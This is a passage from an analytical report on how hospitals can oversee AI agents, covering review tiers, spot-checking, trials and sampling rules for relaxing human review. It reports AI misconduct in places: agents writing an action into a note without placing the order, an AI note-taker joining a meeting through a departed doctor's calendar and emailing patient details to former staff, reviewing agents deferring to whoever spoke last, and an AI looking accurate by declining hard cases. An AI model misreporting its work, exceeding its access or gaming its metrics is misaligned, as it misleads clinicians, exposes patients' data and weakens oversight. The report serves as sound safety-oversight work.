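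The formula leaves out the value of staff time. In the first example, full review prevents 3 harms in 10,000 reviews, or one in about 3,300. At a minute per review, preventing one harm takes about 56 hours. A pharmacist might prevent more than one injury by spending those hours with patients on the ward, but the hospital would have to give the pharmacist that time, and many would cut the post instead. If each review takes only ten seconds, as many of Mayo's did, preventing one harm takes about nine hours, and full review is much easier to defend.

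It also leaves out checks after release, which prevent harm only if someone can still undo the error. If pharmacists review every order the next morning and half of the harmful errors are still correctable, 3.5 of the 5 harms remain, but for single injections all 5 remain.

Other omissions are harder to quantify. A death counts the same as a rash, and the catch rate and error rate stay fixed, although both could change once people review fewer cases. Review can also do harm by delaying an urgent drug or changing a correct decision.

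Finally, the formula treats errors as unrelated. If a software update causes the same error in patient after patient, a random 10% check with a 60% catch rate picks up 6% of the affected cases, so on average reviewers first catch the error at about the 17th affected patient. If they recognise the pattern and the hospital stops the software at once, the sample might spare thousands of later patients. This is the best argument for random checks, but it fails if reviewers look at the sample only once a month.

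### Why agents need a different kind of check

An AI agent's errors can compound over the steps of a task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failure spoils the result, an agent completes 82% of 20-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time. Real agents don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because they sometimes correct their mistakes and because an early mistake can cause several later ones.

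Roberts and Kowalczyk argue in *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (2026) that hospitals must govern every step an agent takes to reach an answer, as well as the answer itself. Their argument holds even though they wrote for the trade association of electronic health record companies, which sell such agents.

A reviewer is more likely to see all the steps involved in an error when spot-checks sample whole tasks rather than single actions. Suppose an agent matches a biopsy result to the wrong patient at step 3 and books that patient's surgery at step 18. A reviewer who reads a random 5% of single actions has a 1 in 400 chance of seeing both steps, while reading a random 5% of whole tasks raises the chance to 1 in 20 for the same amount of reading.

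Spot-checking whole tasks isn't enough to oversee rare decisions. If an agent changes a drug dose in only one task out of 500, a sample of 100 tasks will most likely include no dose changes. The hospital would have to review all dose changes, or a large share of them, separately.

One fault can also affect many people before anyone checks. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an AI note-taker that joined an online meeting about liver patients at an Ontario hospital in September 2024. It got in through the calendar of a doctor who had left 15 months earlier but was still on the invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there. Every step worked as designed, so a reviewer checking each step separately might have passed them all.

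A hospital can't assign an AI agent to an oversight tier if it doesn't know the agent is in use. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) warns of "agent sprawl", in which departments adopt agents separately, the agents' jobs overlap, it is unclear who owns them, and one agent's actions disrupt another's work. For example, a scheduling agent might move an operation to a date that the insurer's approval doesn't cover. In a survey of 250 US health care leaders that Brinsa cites, 72% reported that staff at least occasionally used AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department.

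### How well agents work in patient records

The most demanding public test is *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, May 2026), which adapted 100 tasks from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Each agent worked in a copy of a record system loaded with altered records of real patients. It had to find the relevant results, decide what to do, place orders and write a note. This took an average of 27 tool calls, which are requests to another system, such as a search for a blood test. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks. For many steps, the grading software checked whether the right order existed in the record afterward.

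GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt, and the next best completed 32%. GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task. If every call had to succeed, a 98% success rate per call would produce a completion rate close to 46%.

GPT-5.5 tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly. In three attempts at each task, it completed 28% of the tasks every time and never completed about 43%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, those figures would have been about 10% and 15%. A hospital that ran the agent twice and sent a doctor only the cases where the two results differed could therefore miss many failures.

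A failed task wouldn't necessarily have harmed anyone. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 rarely reached a wrong conclusion and more often left out something the graders required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. But when the agent had to act, its most common failure was writing the correct action in its note without placing the order, so a doctor who read only the note could think a scan had been ordered when it hadn't.

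Agents do much better on short tasks. MedAgentBench, a 2025 test, consists mostly of single steps such as retrieving a laboratory value or placing an order. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the models first tested on it completed between 4% and 70% of tasks. On a second version, GPT-4.1 completed 91%, and 98% once researchers gave it a memory. GPT-4.1 is older than GPT-5.5, so task length probably explains much of the gap between their scores of 98% and 46%, although the two tests also grade differently.

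*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 2,931 clinical questions about records stored in FHIR, the standard format for exchanging data between record systems. The agents had trouble both retrieving the right data and reasoning about it.

Models released since these tests probably score higher, but a higher score still wouldn't show how an agent performs with real patients and staff who are being interrupted. In *Clinical AI agents*, Ardic (2026) reviewed the evidence in November and found mostly technical tests, prototypes and conceptual frameworks, with little prospective evaluation in routine care.

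### Published ways of sorting decisions

Several groups have proposed tiers for AI agents, mostly in 2026. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* sorts agents by how severe and direct the harm from an error could be. Level R0 covers administrative work, R1 information for patients, R2 clinical decision support, and R3 direct or time-critical action.

This is easy to apply, but R0 assumes that administrative errors have little direct effect on patients' safety. A delayed cancer referral or an understaffed night shift would fall into R0, and either could harm patients. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), based on 20 interviews, reports a similar concern from one participant, who warned that if AI wrote patients' histories straight into permanent records without human oversight, some of the mistakes would severely affect lives once there were enough patients.

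Hughes (2026), an AI product developer, proposes in *Healthcare AI Governance* that hospitals instead control what an agent may do according to how reversible its actions are. Hughes argues that hospitals should consider what an agent can break as well as how sensitive its data are. This approach handles referrals and refusals better than R0 does. Its weakness is that an action the software can undo may still be irreversible for the patient. A clerk can cancel a wrongly sent message with one click, but that helps only if someone notices the error before the patient follows the advice.

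Other proposals rank agents by independence. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has five levels, from "hands on", where a person stays closely involved, to "mind off", where people only set policies. It distinguishes what an agent can do from what the organisation will let it do and take responsibility for. It predicts that most real applications will stay in the lowest three levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) names its levels after the user's role. At the least independent level, an "operator" directs every action. At more independent levels, an "approver" steps in only for specified risks, and an "observer" can only watch. Such scales go back to a ten-level scale that engineers drew up for remote-controlled undersea vehicles.

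Independence levels describe an arrangement, but a hospital still has to decide which level each decision should get. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* points out that existing frameworks don't define how oversight should increase with autonomy or how much review is enough to be meaningful. The doctors who signed Cigna's refusals in 1.2 seconds were formally approvers, but that is too little time for a meaningful review.

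A hospital could also loosen its oversight of an agent step by step as the agent proves reliable, while keeping monitoring and records in place. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes this for agents in general. Utah's plan for renewals works roughly this way, but the approach can go wrong without pass marks, which Doctronic lacks.

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) has AI agents review other agents' work and call in a clinician when certain conditions are met. In its tests, the system often asked for human review even when its agents were more than 90% confident, mostly because it rated the case as high-risk. That is better than escalating only when the AI is uncertain. But the reviewing agents may miss the same errors as the first agent, and they may be too agreeable. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for academic medical centres,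 cites research in which models tended to adopt the view of the latest authoritative input, so an agent asked to verify a diagnosis may confirm it just because a clinician proposed it.

### Guidance from accreditors and doctors

In 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published general guidance for US hospitals called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It recommends asking how close an AI tool is to decisions about patient care and what could go wrong if it performs poorly. Under the guidance, hospitals should check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than administrative and documentation tools, which they can check "periodically".

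This is a reasonable way to divide a small quality team's time, but it has the same blind spot as level R0. It also concerns how often to test a tool, not how many of the tool's decisions a person should review. A hospital could test a drug-ordering agent every week and still release all its orders unread.

In 2026 CHAI released more detailed playbooks and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certification covers a hospital's governance, data management, monitoring and training. It doesn't validate individual AI products, the trade magazine 24x7 reports, so it isn't evidence that any particular decision can go without review.

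The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, takes a stricter position. In policies adopted at its 2026 annual meeting, it says that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker", and that physicians should oversee it wherever it is used in patient care. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the AMA also opposes letting autonomous or semiautonomous systems replace physicians' review in coverage decisions.

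For refusals of coverage, the policy is well founded. As a general rule, it is hard to reconcile with the eye-screening software that has operated without a human reader since 2018, unless "oversight" includes checking a sample. Doctors also have a professional interest in keeping the final say. The AMA's framework for agents, released in October, is less restrictive. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that the framework would require evidence before agents perform clinical functions, and that its four questions concern which tasks an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable.

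### Three proposed tiers

Three tiers are probably enough, because staff have to remember them.

- **Full review:** always before the decision takes effect.
- **Targeted spot-checking:** rules or software pick out the risky cases for a person, who also checks a small random sample of the rest.
- **Random spot-checking:** decisions take effect at once, and a person checks a random sample soon afterward.

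A decision belongs under full review if one error could do serious harm before anyone could undo it. It can move to targeted spot-checking if the hospital has good reason to think it can tell the risky cases from the safe ones. Random spot-checking suits decisions where errors do little harm or are easy to correct.

The last column of the table gives the basis for each placement. "Data" means researchers tried the arrangement, or one very close to it, on real cases and measured errors or outcomes. "Part data" means they measured something relevant, for example in shadow mode or a simulation. "Judgment" means the placement is based mainly on reasoning about harm and reversibility.

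| Decision | Main reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Full review** | | |
| Replies about symptoms | A missed emergency can kill, and even weak review stops some errors | Part data |
| Refusals of coverage | An appeal can't undo the delay | Part data |
| Orders that an agent both chooses and places | No professional has yet made the decision | Part data |
| Orders for high-alert drugs such as potassium chloride | One wrong dose can kill | Judgment |
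| Renewals of anticoagulants | Safety depends on recent tests and events | Judgment |
| Transfers out of intensive care | Software and doctors often disagree about borderline patients | Part data |
| Nurse staffing for each shift | Each decision affects many patients | Judgment |
| Medicines, allergies, diagnoses and orders in AI-drafted notes | Other staff act on them | Part data |
| **Targeted spot-checking** | | |
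| Cervical smears that a machine ranks lowest | The unread slides held few of the serious cases | Data |
| Blood results within set limits | The laboratory can repeat a test | Part data |
| Orders for low-risk drugs such as bisacodyl | Mayo's pharmacists changed none of the 643 that passed the rules | Part data |
| Overrides of serious drug warnings | Pharmacists can find the dangerous ones from the record | Part data |
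| Renewals of cholesterol drugs, with tests up to date | Harm is slow, and software can check the record | Judgment |
| Requests for insurance approval | The insurer returns a poor request | Judgment |
| The rest of an AI-drafted note | Errors there are usually less dangerous | Judgment |
| **Random spot-checking** | | |
| Reminder calls | A needless call wastes a minute | Data |
| Coding of routine visits | The hospital can correct old bills | Part data |
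| Prompts to start discharge paperwork | Doctors still decide when the patient leaves | Part data |
| Replies about parking and opening hours | Errors seldom affect health | Judgment |
| Clinic bookings before a doctor's deadline | The doctor has already limited the delay | Judgment |

Only two of the 20 tier placements rest on good data. One is for cervical smears, some of which laboratories can leave unread because a large trial measured what the screening machine missed, and because women come back for another test. Cervical cancer can kill, so severity alone needn't keep a decision under full review. Nobody has comparable evidence for drug orders or patient messages.

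The placement of notes is the most doubtful. The participant who feared mistakes in permanent records would presumably object to it, and a partial check could miss an examination that the scribe invented. A hospital that shares this worry could keep reviewing every note in full until it has measured which errors its signers catch. Nurse staffing could also be given lighter review, since it looks administrative and managers are busy, but a department makes so few of these decisions that full review takes little time.

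For bookings, the hospital would also have to compare waiting times between groups of patients, as the overbooking example showed. It would need a similar comparison for any decision that divides a limited supply among patients.

Urgency can justify acting before a review, even where the table requires the review first. For example, an antidote may do more good if given at once than after a check, and staff can review the order later. Some decisions need full review whatever their tier in the table, because a product's authorisation or a state's insurance rules require a person to review every case.

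Software can also sort a case into the wrong tier, as with the message about a swollen calf. Clinicians or other staff who review random samples from the lower two tiers therefore need to check whether each case belonged there.

### Placing an agent's work

An agent that handles a whole task will often take actions that belong in different tiers. In a single request, an agent on a refill desk might read the record, ask the patient questions, renew a cholesterol drug and renew the blood thinner apixaban. Putting the agent in one tier would either send every request to a doctor or let it renew apixaban without full review. It makes more sense to assign each action to a tier and have the agent stop for approval before any action that needs full review.

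The person who approves that action has to see how the agent reached it. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) recommends giving reviewers the relevant evidence, the proposed action, any remaining uncertainty, and the authority to pause, reject or resume the work. It also warns against making review so burdensome that it becomes a formality. For apixaban, a short screen showing the latest kidney test, the date of the last visit and any answer the agent flagged as concerning would probably help the reviewer more than a log of 42 tool calls.

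*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* would let agents do low-risk work automatically, including watching laboratory trends and spotting missing tests. These are sensible tasks to hand over because an unnecessary alert does little harm. A missed alert can do more, and a sample of the agent's actions will never include it, because an agent that overlooks a rising potassium level takes no action. The hospital would have to sample patients instead and check whether the agent should have acted.

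Hospitals should also limit how far an agent can spread an error before a person checks its work. An agent that sends messages could pause after the first 50 until someone has read a few of them, and do the same after every change to the model or its instructions. The number 50 is a guess, but without some limit, an agent working overnight could repeat one mistake for every patient on its list before staff arrive in the morning.

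## What outcome data would justify less review

A hospital that wants to review a decision less can collect four kinds of evidence. From weakest to strongest, they are agreement between the AI and its reviewers, errors judged by independent experts, harm to patients, and a randomised comparison of full with reduced review.

### Four kinds of evidence

Agreement with the reviewer is the easiest measure to collect, because review logs already record it, but it assumes that the reviewer is right. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 breast X-rays in Denmark. With the AI set to raise about as many false alarms as the radiologists did, it flagged 1,156 of the cancers found at screening, compared with the radiologists' 1,252. The AI also flagged 117 women who had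 a normal screening result but were diagnosed with cancer within two years, while the radiologists flagged 39. Judged by agreement with the screening result, all 117 would have counted as the AI's mistakes. With the later diagnoses included, the AI flagged 1,273 cancers and the radiologists 1,291.

Independent experts can find errors that the regular reviewers and the AI both missed, provided they see the full record and don't know what either decided. They need to score the steps as well as the result. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 96 heart patients' hospital stays to seven AI systems, releasing the evidence in the order it became available. Three people with clinical backgrounds separately scored each decision in a sample, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. Of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included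 a decision with moderate or severe potential for harm, often a missing urgent action. No patient was exposed to these decisions, so the figure is a judgment about risk. An AI model that scored the same decisions differed from the clinicians most on potential harm, so a hospital shouldn't leave the scoring of harm to software.

Harm to patients matters more than anyone's opinion of a decision, but a hospital has to look for it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers searched for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Voluntary incident reports do badly on all three, since staff report only a small share of problems and the reports don't show how many patients were at risk. Even a careful count can mislead if the hospital only compares one year with the next, because the patients and staff change too, a problem that random assignment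 deals with.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best model is MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two ways of reading their mammograms. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score, and for higher scores the AI also marked suspicious areas. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double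 reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues. If the AI failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the mammogram.

The table combines the main result with workload and detection figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Interval cancers are cancers doctors diagnose after a normal screen and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

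| | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. At 50 readings an hour, that is about 970 fewer hours of reading. The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% slightly overstates the benefit of AI. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause trouble before the next screen, or ever. Interval cancers are the better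 test because screening failed to find them in time.

The trial took place at a single reading centre with one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Because a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, the result supports going from two readings to one but doesn't prove that hospitals can do without a radiologist's reading.

### How to show that less review is not much worse

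A hospital that reviews fewer decisions usually hopes to save time without a large increase in harm, rather than to reduce errors. A **non-inferiority** trial is designed to test whether any increase in harm is acceptably small. Before the trial, researchers set a margin, which is the largest increase they would accept. Afterward, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference in harm between spot-checking and full review. Spot-checking passes only if the unfavourable end of the interval is within the margin.

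The MASAI trial's non-inferiority margin was 20% more interval cancers. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The data are compatible with up to 18% more interval cancers, which is just inside the margin. This is a much stronger finding than "no significant difference", which almost any trial will produce if it is small enough.

The choice of margin is partly a value judgment. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* explains that FDA guidance typically calls for a new drug to preserve at least half of the old one's proven benefit. MASAI's margin looks generous by that standard. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which second readings found 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. The margin was 20% of the control group's interval cancers, or 0.35 per 1,000, so it allowed for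 losing most of what a second reader adds. Preserving half would have required a margin of about 12%, which the result would not have met. The comparison is rough, and the higher detection rate makes a real loss unlikely, but a hospital should do this calculation before it picks a margin.

Most hospitals can't do it yet, because they haven't measured their reviewers' catch rate.

A poorly run trial can make spot-checking look safer than it is. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, warn that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless", because anything that makes the two groups more alike makes the new method look acceptable. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020) report in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* that if 10% of patients get the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Similarly,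 if clinicians in the full-review group approved each decision in four seconds, spot-checking would look as good as full review because neither group was getting much review. Planting known errors in both groups would show whether clinicians in the full-review group were really reviewing.

### What zero errors can prove

Trials are expensive, so hospitals will often have only a run of cases in which nothing went wrong. The **rule of three** estimates how high the true error rate could plausibly be after such a run. If reviewers find no serious errors in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, and says it works for more than 30 cases.

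The rule comes from setting the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases to 5%. If the true error rate is *p*, that chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* (2013) describes a hospital that moved low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to beds without heart monitors. None of the first 100 patients came to harm, but the true rate could still have been as high as 3%. If none of the 250 cases in the first phase of Utah's renewal pilot led to harm, the limit would be 1.2%. For the 1,250 cases in the first two phases together, it would be 0.24%, or about one in 420.

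The table shows the other side of the problem, which is how easily a small sample misses errors that do occur.

| Cases checked | Upper limit if none has an error | Chance of including an error that occurs in 0.5% of cases | Chance if it occurs in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 39% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 71% | 22% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Over 99% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 99% | 95% |

A manager who checks 100 decisions a month will most likely see no errors even if one in 200 is wrong. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of seeing any is just under 10%. A hospital that makes 100,000 such decisions a year would still make about 100 errors at that lower rate.

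These figures assume that the person checking notices every error in the sample. If they catch only 60%, 250 clean cases provide about as much evidence as 150 would with perfect checking, and the limit rises from 1.2% to 2%.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies separately to each group of patients. If only 50 of 1,250 clean cases involved children, the limit for children is about 6%.

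Zero harm is the wrong target when some harm would occur anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller planned for 1,250 patients, the number the researchers thought feasible within two years. If none had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on their rate at 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in a group of that kind, so they added comparison groups. A hospital counting falls or kidney damage after AI-approved prescriptions would also need comparison groups.

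### A protocol in four stages

A hospital could build up the evidence in stages, with each stage exposing patients to a little more of the AI's unreviewed work.

| Stage | Who decides | What the hospital measures | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow mode | Staff, without seeing the AI's answer | The AI's errors, including those it shares with staff | Serious errors below a set limit |
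| 2. Full review with independent scoring | Staff approve or change each AI decision | Errors left after review, and the catch rate | The same limit, and a known catch rate |
| 3. Randomised reduction | Chance assigns each case to full or reduced review | The difference in remaining errors and in harm | The unfavourable end of the interval is inside the margin |
| 4. Stratified sampling | The AI, except in risky or declined cases | Error rates in each group of cases | Nothing: sampling continues while the AI is in use |

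The first two stages measure different things. In shadow mode, as in the Mayo Clinic's test of drug orders, the AI doesn't influence staff, so the hospital can compare their decisions with the AI's. In the second stage, staff see the AI's answer before deciding, so automation bias can appear. In both stages, independent experts score a random sample of cases, including those where staff and the AI agreed.

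Factories have long measured their inspectors' work in the same way. ASTM, which publishes industrial standards, uses the term "checking inspection" for sampling items that a crew has already fully inspected, to measure how well the crew inspects.

For AI agents, the second stage should also cover what happens after a reviewer steps in. When Chen and colleagues gave AI systems a detailed correction of their first error, the systems fixed it 73.6% of the time, compared with 24.8% when they were only told to reconsider. But after a detailed correction, 30.2% of runs introduced something new and potentially unsafe, compared with 19.7% of runs where the system was only told to reconsider. A hospital shouldn't count an agent's error as corrected until someone has checked the agent's next few steps.

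### Renewing a cholesterol drug

Suppose a group of clinics receives 6,000 requests a month to renew statins, which lower cholesterol. The AI would approve 5,000 and pass the 1,000 it declines to staff. An error means approving a renewal that a careful pharmacist would have stopped, such as one for a patient whose cardiologist has changed the dose. A serious error is one that could put the patient in hospital, for example because a new antibiotic makes the statin toxic to muscle. All the numbers in this example are invented.

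In shadow mode, pharmacists score a random 1,500 of the AI's approvals against the full record. They find 15 errors (1%), none serious, so the upper confidence limit for the serious error rate is 0.2%. They also score 200 of the requests the AI declined, to check whether it declined the right ones.

In the second stage, the pharmacists score another 1,500 approvals and again find 15 errors. The clinic's staff had corrected nine of them, which suggests a catch rate of 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could be from about a third to over 80%. The hospital therefore plants 100 faulty renewals in the staff's queue and blocks them from reaching a pharmacy. Staff catch 60, which narrows the range to 50–70%.

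The hospital now estimates that full review reduces the share of approved renewals containing an error from about 1% to about 0.4%. Preserving half of that reduction means a margin of 0.3 percentage points.

In the third stage, software randomly assigns each approval to full review or to a smaller check, in which staff spend twice as long on the riskiest fifth and the rest go out unread. If the hospital expects both groups to end up with errors in 0.4% of renewals, the number it needs in each group is:

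n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the expected error rate, 0.004, and *d* is the margin, 0.003. The two constants give the trial an 80% chance of passing if the methods are equally good, and a 2.5% chance if the smaller check is worse by exactly the margin. The trial needs about 7,000 renewals per group, or 14,000 in total, which these clinics handle in under three months.

Suppose independent pharmacists find 28 remaining errors in the full-review group and 30 among the 7,000 renewals that got the smaller check. The difference in error rates is then at most about 0.24 percentage points, and the smaller check passes. If they find 40 errors instead of 30, the difference could be as large as 0.4 points, and the smaller check fails.

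Scoring the 14,000 renewals at five minutes each takes nearly 1,200 hours. Full review of 60,000 approvals a year takes 2,000 hours at two minutes each, and the smaller check takes 800, so the trial uses about as many hours as the smaller check would save in a year. That is worthwhile for a decision the clinics will make for a decade, but not for a tool they may replace next spring.

### Which cases to sample

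Once the smaller check is routine, the hospital needs a sample that covers every kind of case. Each month, staff review the riskiest 1,000 approvals before release. A pharmacist then checks a random 5% of the other 4,000 approvals and a random 50 of the 1,000 requests the AI declined.

It is useful to check a sample of the cases an AI declines, even though a person handles them. An AI can appear more accurate by declining anything difficult, and a sudden change in what it declines may be the first sign of a fault. Reviewers can also use the sample to see whether staff decide these cases well, which matters because they are likely to be the hardest.

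To estimate the total number of errors, the hospital has to account for the different sampling rates. If staff find 30 errors in the 1,000 risky approvals and the pharmacist finds one in the random 5% sample, that one error represents about 20, so the estimate is about 50 errors rather than 31. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on one case.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighting in a self-adjusting method. An expert reviews every decision for which the AI's confidence is below a threshold, plus a random fraction of the rest. Each error moves the threshold so that the share of errors nobody reviews stays close to a chosen target, even if the confidence scores are poor. But the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. If the expert randomly checks 5% of the decisions above the threshold,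 the true share could still differ from the target by 20 percentage points or more after 100 errors. The method also assumes that the expert corrects every error they see, which hospital reviewers don't.

An AI can perform well on average and still do badly for one group of patients. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined software that extracts social information, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The software agreed with people 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. An auditing method that used earlier results to choose what to check next came to focus on the weak categories.

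Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that AI-supported reading in the MASAI trial found 71.1% of cancers in women with extremely dense breasts, compared with 60% for two readers. The trial didn't record race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the benefit was equal across those groups.

For the statin renewals, the hospital could compare patients by age, kidney function, language and clinic, and check extra cases from smaller groups so that each group has at least 100 checks. If it makes 20 comparisons, about one will look bad by chance. A poor result in one group should therefore lead to more checks there first, unless the errors are serious.

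### When full review returns

Decades ago, manufacturers wrote rules for when to return from sampling to full inspection. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan by H. F. Dodge in which an inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a fraction. If the inspector finds a defective item, they go back to checking everything. The US defence standard *MIL-STD-1916* also requires a return to full inspection after an interruption of more than three working days, or after any change to the product or to stable production. If the inspector finds a critical defect, someone must also inspect everything made since the last good item.

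A hospital could adopt most of this plan, but not its rule of starting to sample once the AI has got 250 cases in a row right. An AI that is wrong in 1% of cases has only an 8% chance of getting any particular 250 in a row right, but if the hospital keeps reviewing until it sees such a run, the AI will produce one after about 1,130 cases on average. The hospital can avoid this problem by testing the AI on a fixed number of cases with a pass mark.

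Returning to full review after every error would also be too strict for statins, where minor errors are expected. The hospital could use these rules instead:

- One serious error in any sample brings back full review for that kind of renewal the same day, and pharmacists re-examine similar renewals released since the last model change.
- Six or more minor errors among the last 600 random checks, about three months' worth, bring back full review until someone finds the cause.
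- A missed monthly sample brings back full review until the pharmacist has done it.

If the error rate in the unread renewals stays at about 0.4%, the second rule will raise a false alarm in roughly 3% of quarters. If the rate triples, the rule will detect it within a quarter about two-thirds of the time. A larger sample would detect the increase sooner but require more review.

None of this works if the hospital has already cut the reviewers' jobs. Full review of the 4,000 unread renewals takes about 130 hours a month, so the rules should name the staff who would do it.

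An update to the AI model counts as a change to the product, so the hospital has to qualify the decision for spot-checking again. A series of updates can gradually make the model worse, a problem known as "biocreep" in drug trials. If a hospital accepts each update that makes up to 10% more errors than the last version, five updates could raise the error rate by 61%. In simulations reported in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), this decline occurred regularly under simple approval policies and much less under policies that limited the risk of wrong approvals. The hospital should therefore compare every update with the version that passed the trial.

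A hospital doesn't need to repeat the whole trial each time the AI is updated. Lång and colleagues planned to store the MASAI mammograms so that researchers could run new versions of the AI on them and compare the results with what happened to the women. A hospital could keep several thousand past renewals with known outcomes, test each update on them, and then run the update in shadow mode for a few weeks. If the update changes what reviewers see, such as how the AI explains its advice, the hospital should also measure the catch rate again.

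### If the harm is too rare to measure

The statin trial is practical because it counts errors, which takes far fewer renewals than counting injuries would. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 leads to a serious injury under full review, and the hospital wants to rule out a 50% increase. By the same formula, it would need about 630,000 renewals in each group, which would take these clinics 21 years. Sceptics can reasonably say that requiring this evidence would amount to a ban on spot-checking, because nobody could meet the standard.

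Hospitals could pool their data, and forty groups of this size could finish in about six months. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated an AI on about 116,000 cases from five screening services with different patients and practices, and its performance held up in all five. But hospitals set up the same software differently, as the tests of drug warnings showed. Each hospital would still need its own smaller check, because a good average could hide one where the software fails.

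The hospital could also test the AI on known errors instead of waiting for them. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested AI on 13,896 mammograms that included 1,254 cancers. At the rate in the Swedish trial, researchers would have had to screen about 187,000 women to find as many. The AI gave its lowest risk score to 26 of the cancers. Radiologists had found only three of those at screening, so leaving the lowest-scoring mammograms unread would have missed three of the 949 cancers that screening found. For statins, the hospital could test the AI on 300 dangerous renewals. If it stopped all of them, its miss rate for errors of that kind would probably be below 1%. But a test set contains only errors that someone has already noticed or thought of.

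Hospitals can also use an earlier measure that predicts harm. Interval cancers are themselves a stand-in for deaths, and the MASAI trial used even earlier measures. The researchers tracked the share of women called back for more tests, because a fall could mean missed cancers. They could also have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had dropped to 3 per 1,000 in the analysis of the first 80,000 women, but the rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

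An early measure is useful only if it tracks the harm. Lång and colleagues note that three-dimensional mammography finds more cancers but hasn't convincingly been shown to reduce interval cancers. Among hospital decisions, overridden drug warnings have some of the better evidence, since the Boston study linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events. Nobody has shown a similar link for edits to AI-drafted notes or for physicians' agreement with an AI.

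Full review has never passed such a test either, which is a good reason to measure catch rates now. But wrongly dropping full review is the greater risk, because patients may be injured before the hospital finds out, whereas wrongly keeping it wastes staff time and can be reversed the next month. Shadow mode and a random sample would be enough proof for replies about parking. For potassium chloride, a hospital that can't afford the trial should keep the pharmacist's review.
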